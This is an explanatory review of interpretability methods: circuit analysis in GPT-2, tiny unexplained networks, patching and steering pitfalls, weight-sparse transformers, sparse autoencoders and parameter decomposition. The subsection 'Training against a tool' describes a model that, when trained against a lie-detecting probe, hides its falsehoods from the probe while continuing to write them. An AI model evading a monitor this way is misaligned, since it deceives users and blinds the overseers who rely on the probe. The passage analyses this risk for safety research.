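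3. **Also at "to",** three name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it into the prediction.

Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, the opposite of what the name movers do. Wang and colleagues suggest they may keep the model from making confident errors. The remaining eight are backup name mover heads, which have little effect until someone ablates the name movers and then take over much of their function.

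With the heads outside the circuit ablated, the average logit difference is 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's 3.56. But the circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running and did not explain what those blocks contribute or how the S-inhibition heads find the second "John". The large gap in their worst-case completeness test also means the circuit misses something. The 87% is an average, so it doesn't explain the model's mistakes. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got only 79.7% of such prompts right.

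### Are these cases cherry-picked?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that published explanations cover heavily cherry-picked parts of models. He adds that even for these parts, a model that ran on the explanation would typically perform worse than a much smaller model.

The percentage of loss an explanation recovers can overstate how much of a network it explains. As language models grow, each further drop in loss takes more training than the last, so even a small model achieves most of the total reduction. Greenblatt estimates that an explanation of curve detectors that recovered about half of the loss probably captured less than a tenth of what training had put into them. He would be satisfied if researchers could explain 90% of almost any randomly chosen part of a model by that second measure. For a model with a trillion parameters, he expects the full explanation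 to need at least 100 million words.

The simplified versions of the addition network have a lower loss than the network itself, so the complaint about performance does not apply to it. The complaint about selection still applies, because Nanda and colleagues chose a task with well-understood mathematics, and many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained on the same task lacked the circles that made the explanation possible. Wu and colleagues came closer to a random sample by reporting on all 100 of their networks, and they could explain only about half.

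The group that described the name circuit in GPT-2 small clearly looked for specific behaviours to explain rather than drawing them at random. In *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, they asked the public to suggest similar behaviours, such as completing acronyms.

It is harder to judge whether the circuit also falls short on performance. The 87% measures the gap between two names on template sentences, and a one-line program that picks the name mentioned only once would get every such sentence right. A fairer test of Greenblatt's point would be to replace the heads with what researchers believe they compute and measure the loss on ordinary text. The causal scrubbing study of induction heads came closer to that, and the standard account recovered only 35%.

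### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

*AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in 2026, shows how hard even tiny networks can be to explain. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which ARC offers as test cases for understanding models completely. ARC has spent the most time on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and update a short list of hidden values after each one.

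Under ARC's demanding standard, an explanation must let someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting the surprising facts about the weights that it depends on. A fact that had a one in two chance of being true counts as one bit. The total should be no more than the number of bits that training needed to select the network.

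The 10-parameter network, which compares two numbers, has been explained in full detail. ARC checked its weights region by region and derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. The explanation took about 40 bits, 22 of which came from two pairs of coefficients being almost exactly equal. ARC also believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers. But the number of regions to check grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so this approach soon becomes impractical.

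ARC has not fully explained the network with 432 parameters, which has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another measures how much the latest number raises that maximum. Extending this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. However, ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, so the handmade network does not explain how the trained one does the task.

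Small size alone does not make a network easy to explain. The addition transformer has roughly 227,000 parameters, over 500 times as many as the 432-parameter network, yet researchers understand it far better. Its 512 neurons mostly repeat one pattern at five frequencies, and the mathematics of that pattern was already familiar. In the 432-parameter network, most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected and show no such pattern. The comparison is not quite fair, because Nanda and colleagues did not try to derive the addition transformer's accuracy from its weights.

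Readers have made some progress on the 432-parameter network since ARC published it. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, a comment on ARC's post, one reader described the signals reaching four of the neurons with a simple formula. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared, and it fits the signals closely (R² = 0.992). The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour and had not looked at ten of the other neurons.

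Another reader, Martin Keane, found that ablating almost any neuron hurt the accuracy badly. Keane then studied how the network stores its answer. The hidden values move along a spiral as the sequence continues, and the output weights convert the angle into a position. A smaller shift indicates whether the largest or second-largest number came first. Another commenter asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy based on this account. Keane replied that it was getting close and later posted a partial analysis. Nobody appears to have published a complete explanation since.

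## Does studying a network this way change it?

Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the addition network, and Wang and colleagues ablated most of the attention heads in GPT-2 small. Both experiments left the weights unchanged, but while they ran, the networks were calculating with activations that no ordinary input had produced. A method can therefore interfere with a network in one way and not in another. The table compares common methods by whether they change a network's weights, activations, training or abilities.

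| Method | Weights | Activations | Training | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Probes | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Patching and ablation | Same | Changed for one run | Same | Changed for one run |
| Replacement models | Same in the original | Changed if inserted | Same for the original | Usually worse if inserted |
| Steering | Same | Changed while in use | Same | May change while in use |
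| Training for readability | Different | Different | Changed | Usually worse for the same computing power |

Recording a network's activations doesn't change the network, because it has to compute them anyway. The researcher saves a copy, which takes memory and time but doesn't affect any later calculation. A probe has its own weights and reads the saved copy without sending anything back to the network.

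A replacement model, which stands in for parts of a network while researchers trace circuits, also leaves the original intact. But the resulting explanation may describe the replacement instead of the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network with a known circuit. One common kind of replacement model reproduced the network's behaviour but turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps.

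### States the network never reaches by itself

Patching changes only one run, but it can put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations on real inputs always fall within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's activation from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, although each number is normal on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that if the natural activations form a convex shape, patching single neurons can always move the activations outside it, unless the shape is a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

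They also measured this in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for three ways of altering activations: adding the average difference in activations between two kinds of input, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions carry a piece of information and swaps only the parts of the activations along those directions. With all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

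Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if it activates a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three ReLU neurons whose activations add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. To turn B into A, they add the average difference between the two classes to the neurons' inputs.

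| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the expected answer, but in the first, the whole score comes from neuron 3, which is never active on a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count the first patch as evidence about how the network recognises A.

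Nobody knows the true mechanisms of real models, so how often this happens in them is hard to tell. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway had a threshold slightly higher than any test prompt reached, so the models' answers stayed the same. If an intervention produced the expected answer only when the planted pathways were switched on, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

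An obvious way to catch these cases is to check how unusual the patched activations are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags activations that are far from their normal distribution, as measured by Mahalanobis distance. Liu and Chen scored several such measures on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model and task. Two other distance measures did worse than guessing on a task about "he" and "she", because the misleading patches looked more normal than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer with a small change, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

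Their own test reruns the patched network while keeping each later neuron within the range it normally has when the model gives that answer, and measures how much of the preference for the answer disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

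In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches of the usual kinds depended on neurons outside their normal range. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron was within its normal range and only the combination of values was unnatural, so misleading patches of that kind could be common and go undetected.

Searching for an intervention is riskier than choosing one in advance. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" and "she" task came mainly through those pathways. They also found a possible natural case in the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. After they prevented the search from using the most obvious directions, 49 of the 154 remaining successes on a test of singular and plural verbs depended on out-of-range neurons. In GPT-2 small, penalising the search for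 producing unnatural activations cut the share of successes on the "he" and "she" task that came through out-of-range pathways from nearly all to under 5%, provided the search could still use the model's normal mechanism.

### Steering a model in use

Steering keeps a change in place while people use the model. For example, a developer might find a direction for politeness and add it to the residual stream at every token. Switching this off restores the original model. While it is on, it alters the input to every calculation that uses that direction, including those unrelated to politeness. Strong steering is more likely to produce unnatural states, and Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

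Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, steered a five-layer model trained on children's stories. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model normally gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers held a neuron that represents hunger at minus five times its normal activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. Because probabilities add up to 1, some other words had to become more likely, so this result doesn't show whether steering damaged the model's general abilities.

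To find out whether steering changes a model's behavior elsewhere, researchers have to compare its loss or test scores on unrelated text with and without steering. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for one number in an attention head's query. Holding that number constant across all kinds of training text raised the average loss by only 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting the query to zero. But the number was already nearly constant, so the result provides little evidence about steering a feature to a value it rarely takes.

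### Training against a tool

Developers can also use a tool's output as a training target. Suppose a probe detects when a model writes something it represents as false, and developers train the model to lower the probe's score. The model could learn to stop writing falsehoods, or to represent them in a direction that the probe doesn't detect. Training rewards both equally. In the second case, the model keeps writing falsehoods and developers can no longer use the probe to detect them.

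A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's work on readable networks, considers this the main limit on the usefulness of less ambitious interpretability methods. The commenter thinks using the tool to compare versions of a model is safer than training directly on the tool's score, although making comparisons would only slow the problem down. More complete explanations might be harder to evade, but this is still a conjecture.

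Attempts to make networks readable provide some evidence of the problem. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues changed a language model's activation function so that its neurons would be less active on average. According to Korznikov and colleagues, Elhage's team warned that this can hide a neuron's extra meanings without removing them. A readability measure based on neuron activity would then overstate the improvement.

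### Making most of the weights zero

Some researchers change how they train a network to make it easier to explain. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

A neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, but in a weight-sparse transformer it connects to only a few. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up connections needed for other things, so training favours keeping each concept in one place. This also makes single numbers in the residual stream, which the group calls channels, more likely to have their own meaning.

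Training starts with a dense network, in which nearly all the weights are in use. After every update, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually reduces the number it keeps over roughly the first half of training. It also allows only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

The group then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

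1. Attach an on-off switch to every node. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel.
2. When a switch is off, hold that node at its average activation over the training text.
3. Leave the model's weights alone and train the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which is roughly what a model would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 86%.

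Researchers call this pruning. What remains is a set of nodes and the nonzero weights between them.

### How the network closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for choosing the right mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP block respond. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
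2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is always the same positive number. It therefore attends most to the position with the largest key, which is the opening mark.
4. The head copies the value from there. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single mark more likely.

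The two neurons and the attention channels together have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses almost a quarter of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that someone could have found the mechanism without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the two other circuits they studied by hand.

One of these determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign that the list is inside another list. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 50 tokens give only 0.04. The group therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite mistake. Dense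 models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

### What readability costs

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted ordinary text equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

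Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form full blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying full blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise. The group expects that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

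Making a sparse model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it both more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues write that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable remains a challenge.

In the circuits for harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. The group picked three simple-looking circuits to explain by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. They write that the circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than replacing nodes with their averages.

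### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

A readable network would be more useful if it could help explain one that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connecting the two with "bridges". Before each attention or MLP block, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half does the reverse. The sparse model is trained to predict text, and also to match the dense model's output when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. The dense model's weights do not change during this training.

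The group tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the channel in the sparse model that represents the type of mark, and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information in matching ways, but don't show that the dense model contains the same circuit.

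### Can the small circuits be trusted?

Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple stories instead of code. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and on the third the advantage was less consistent. But pruning also found circuits for behaviour the model did not have. Drori invented a task in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time. The natural version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

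Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". Drori pruned the model using only sentences that named one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it could not have been relying on the second method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and many of the resulting circuits gave the right word a probability close to zero.

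Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training, because pruning selects for circuits that are small and get the task right, and these circuits did both without working as the model does. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, is more faithful. With averages, though, even the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 100 nodes. The 16-fold difference in size therefore needs checking with a pruning method that also tests for faithfulness.

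*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero ones in sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. This is evidence for sparse training, and it doesn't depend on finding a small circuit.

### Limiting active neurons instead

The children's story model that Korznikov and colleagues built has ordinary weights but limits how many neurons can be active. Each of its five MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons. At each token, a block keeps the activations of its eight most active neurons and sets the rest to zero.

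To measure readability, the group had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use only that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new text. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 60.5% for a dense model that predicted stories equally well. A dense model with as many neurons reached only 66.7%, so the improvement came mainly from limiting activity.

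The limit on active neurons seems to reduce efficiency less than sparse weights do, at least at this size. The equally good dense model had 1,024 neurons per block, an eighth as many as the limited model. Among the 35 models the group trained, those with 8 active neurons needed about 2.3 times as many neurons in total as those with 64 to reach the same loss.

The circuits were also small. The group looked for circuits behind 15 single predictions, and for 14 of them, 50 or fewer neurons recovered at least 95% of the probability the full model gave its answer. The median was 12 neurons. However, these circuits include only MLP neurons, and each explains one prediction rather than a whole task. The group also set everything else to zero, the kind of ablation that worried Drori.

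### Explaining existing models or designing readable ones

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a long-standing disagreement between researchers who design models to be explained and those who explain models after training. The first group believes that only models designed to be explained can be explained faithfully, and that these models need not perform worse. The second group believes that ordinary models can be explained, even if it is very difficult, and will remain more widely useful.

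The best argument for readable design is that it can make explanations much simpler. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares the sparse circuits with the one Wang and colleagues found for choosing a name in GPT-2 small. That circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The essay says that about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity in a sparse model. It notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models for the purpose while Wang and colleagues explained an existing one.

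Madsen and colleagues object that many supposedly readable designs are only partly readable. In some older language networks, the attention scores were easy to read, but the representations they applied to came from a part of the network that nobody could explain. The objection applies less to the weight-sparse transformers, because the constraint covers every part except a simple table of which token tends to follow which.

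Cost is a bigger problem for methods that train a new sparse model. Madsen and colleagues point out that companies usually choose an existing general-purpose model and think about explaining it later. An explanation of a model with different weights doesn't tell them how theirs works. Studying the model already in use is more direct, even if the explanation is messier. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits an existing model's weights into sparse parts to try to get some of the benefits of sparsity without training a replacement.

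Gao and colleagues would like to build readable sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in dense models. They don't propose replacing the most capable models with sparse ones. Another option is to train a bridged sparse model only on text related to one important behaviour, such as deception, which would take less computing power. Both plans depend on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. The evidence for this is modest so far: the trouble both kinds of model have with long lists, the two bridge experiments, and a finding that both tend to do poorly at predicting the same tokens.

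## How are features extracted, and what is lost?

Many researchers leave the model unchanged and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split the model's activations into features. A group at Anthropic turned to SAEs after it tried training models in which few neurons are active at once and failed to get neurons that each respond to a single feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, explain the problem with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must split its probability equally among three tokens for the other inputs, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls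 to ln 2, or 0.69. Training on text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the example involves no superposition. SAEs avoid this problem because researchers train them to reproduce activations, not to predict tokens.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If x is the list of activations at one token, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)
x̂ = W_d f + b

The first line, the encoder, turns x into f, which holds one activation for each feature in the dictionary. The second line, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from those features. Each column of the matrix W_d is one feature's direction, so x̂ is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a list of constants b. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants b and c to lower

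‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and x̂. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its weight. Designers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer, without turning any feature off.

Suppose x = (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). One description of x uses the first two features, with activations 3 and 4. Another uses only the third, with activation 5. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second.

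The encoder has to find that description in one step. If it only measured how far x extends in each feature's direction, it would get 3, 4 and 5, and the SAE would rebuild x as (6, 8), twice its actual value. Training can correct this. If each row of W_e is five times the feature's direction and every entry of c is −20, the encoder gets −5, 0 and 5 before ReLU and 0, 0 and 5 after it, so the SAE rebuilds x exactly.

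The penalty also makes activations smaller than their true values, an effect researchers call shrinkage. When only the third feature is active, with activation s, the training loss is (5 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best activation is 4.5, although the true value is 5.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK encoder keeps the *k* largest totals at each token and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to reduce the reconstruction error. In the example, an encoder with *k* = 1 can use the plain readings 3, 4 and 5. It keeps the 5 and reconstructs (3, 4) without shrinkage.

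TopK gives a simple token as many features as a complicated one. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. Two other designs also reduce shrinkage. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and passes on any activation above it in full, and gated SAEs compute whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has produced the best reconstructions for a given number of active features, but that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful. Researchers now use the original design mainly as a baseline.

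### Larger dictionaries and larger models

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion tokens, and found features for narrower things such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. When they held a feature at a high value while the model wrote, the text matched their interpretation of the feature.

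Such features might reflect patterns in the training text instead of anything the model had learned. To check, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. The new SAE found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

Anthropic then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the group had trained the SAEs only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a TopK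 SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens.

Anyone can now download SAEs for smaller models. Barez and colleagues name Gemma Scope 2, which uses JumpReLU on Google's Gemma 3 models, as one of the main open resources for models with more than 10 billion parameters. Other researchers have extended SAEs into crosscoders, which find one set of features for several layers, and transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input.

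A more recent variant reduces the number of features a person has to read. An ordinary SAE produces a new set at every token, and many of them concern syntax or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary work on a turn-averaged SAE, which averages the residual stream over a conversational turn and finds features of the average. If both SAEs activate 50 features per input, a 400-token answer gives 20,000 activations to read with an ordinary SAE and 50 with a turn-averaged one.

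The researchers extracted both ordinary and turn-averaged features from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The most active ordinary features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Averaging also loses detail. When a language model had to use a turn's features to pick it out from ten turns, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary features and 74% with the averaged ones. But when asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time.

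### Why a small rise in loss matters

Researchers can measure what an SAE leaves out by inserting its reconstruction into the model and checking how much worse the model predicts text. The GPT-4 SAE scores 98.2% on a scale where 0% means setting the residual stream to zero and 100% means the intact model. The loss looks much larger when the same result is expressed in training compute, because GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

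Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the first kind of score makes it impossible to tell how good a reconstruction is. The problem, as in Greenblatt's objection to percentages of recovered loss, is that the last small drops in loss take most of the training. For example, a small model that Goodfire trained chooses among 50,277 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of 10.8. The model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training and 2.71 at the end. An SAE that raised the loss from 2.71 to 3.02 would preserve 96% of the improvement over guessing, but it would return the loss to its level after only 8% of training.

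That last 0.31 may also include most of what makes a model interesting. Bushnaq suggests that GPT-4 with 95% of its circuits destroyed might still handle many of the most common tokens. The GPT-4 result was the best he knew of at the time, and he guessed that most SAEs would recover 1% to 10% of the training compute, or less. These figures are for one SAE in one layer, but tracing a circuit requires several at once, and their errors can add up.

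Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 study, largely agreed. He replied that comparison with a zeroed residual stream gives misleadingly large numbers and that he prefers to think in terms of compute. Converting loss to compute is difficult too, because it requires a reliable curve of one against the other for the model in question. Both agreed that reconstruction is only part of what makes an SAE good. A model's own neurons, after all, reconstruct its activations perfectly. Gao proposed also measuring whether a short explanation can state exactly when each feature is active. His paper gives the example of a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high mark to the explanation that it responds to every "stop".

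A larger dictionary reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fits a trend for SAEs on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in which about 19% of the variance would remain unexplained at any dictionary size. Gao and colleagues also had to include a constant error term to fit their results, and suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise. Another approach is to retrain the model around a fixed SAE so that the model's activations fit the dictionary better. Barez and colleagues report that this can largely preserve performance, but the features then describe the retrained model, not the original.

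### Dead, split and absorbed features

Some features in a dictionary do nothing. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million tokens. In their smallest SAE, 2% of the features were dead, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of its 34 million features in use. Gao and colleagues had up to 90% dead features until they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With these changes, 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead.

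Splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues' 512-feature SAE had one feature for base64, a code that represents computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their 4,096-feature SAE had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third responded to base64 that encodes readable text, a pattern the researchers didn't recognize at first. An SAE with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

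Some of these finer features describe real differences in the model's behaviour. The digit feature, for example, makes the model less likely to predict another digit next, because the tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token. Bricken and colleagues therefore suggest that a small dictionary summarises a larger set of true features. But nothing in an SAE's training determines how finely to divide features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, but would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

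Absorption leaves gaps in a general feature. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for tokens that start with S, which doesn't activate on "short" because the SAE has a separate feature for that word. This arrangement lowers the penalty. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0), "short" has the direction (0, 1), and the token "short" produces the activation (1, 1). Both features are then active, and the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" feature instead points diagonally, at (0.71, 0.71), it can represent the token alone with an activation of 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as good, but anyone who uses the first feature to find words starting with S will miss "short". A probe is a more direct tool for finding a concept that researchers have chosen in advance.

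Features also depend on the random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting weights and the order of its training data. Citing work by Paulo and Belrose, Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers retrain an SAE with a different seed. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary much more.

Bricken and colleagues had found more encouraging results when they compared SAEs from two separately trained one-layer models. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But features that respond to the same text can have different effects. The activations of the two models' Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91, while their effects on the scores of possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. The second correlation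 was low mostly because of small effects on unrelated tokens.

The example with (3, 4) shows why an SAE's features may not be the ones the model uses. Two different sets of features described that activation exactly, and training favored the set with the smaller penalty. When many directions overlap, as they probably do in language models, the activations alone may not determine which description is right. SAEs may not be needed for sparsity either, since Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons give equally sparse descriptions.

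### Decomposing the weights instead

An SAE describes a model's activations, but not how the weights produce them. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and any given input should require as few of them as possible. Researchers had tried this mainly on toy networks before *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a whole language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

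VPD writes each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how far an input x extends along one direction, v, and outputs that multiple of another direction, u. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

A separate network then predicts how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on and one with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The model's output should hardly change, whatever combination of multipliers is used. VPD tests some combinations at random and searches adversarially for others that change the output as much as possible. A penalty also pushes the importance values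 towards zero.

Testing combinations is stricter than turning off all the unimportant subcomponents together. Suppose one subcomponent raises a token's score by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Turning off both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only turned them off together could miss them. Turning off just one changes the score, so VPD has to treat both as important. Testing combinations also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because the copies marked unimportant would sometimes be switched on as well, making the output far too large.

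The group applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, VPD used about 10,000 overall and an average of 205 at each token. In further runs, the group varied the number available from half to four times as many, and VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000, counted somewhat differently. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly every feature available.

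| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that the subcomponents almost add up to the original weights, but a description that uses all of them at every token explains little. The fourth row is a better test of the claim that about 205 subcomponents are enough. In that test, the model predicts text as well as it did after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, because the GPT-4 SAE covered only one layer. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 is a far larger model.

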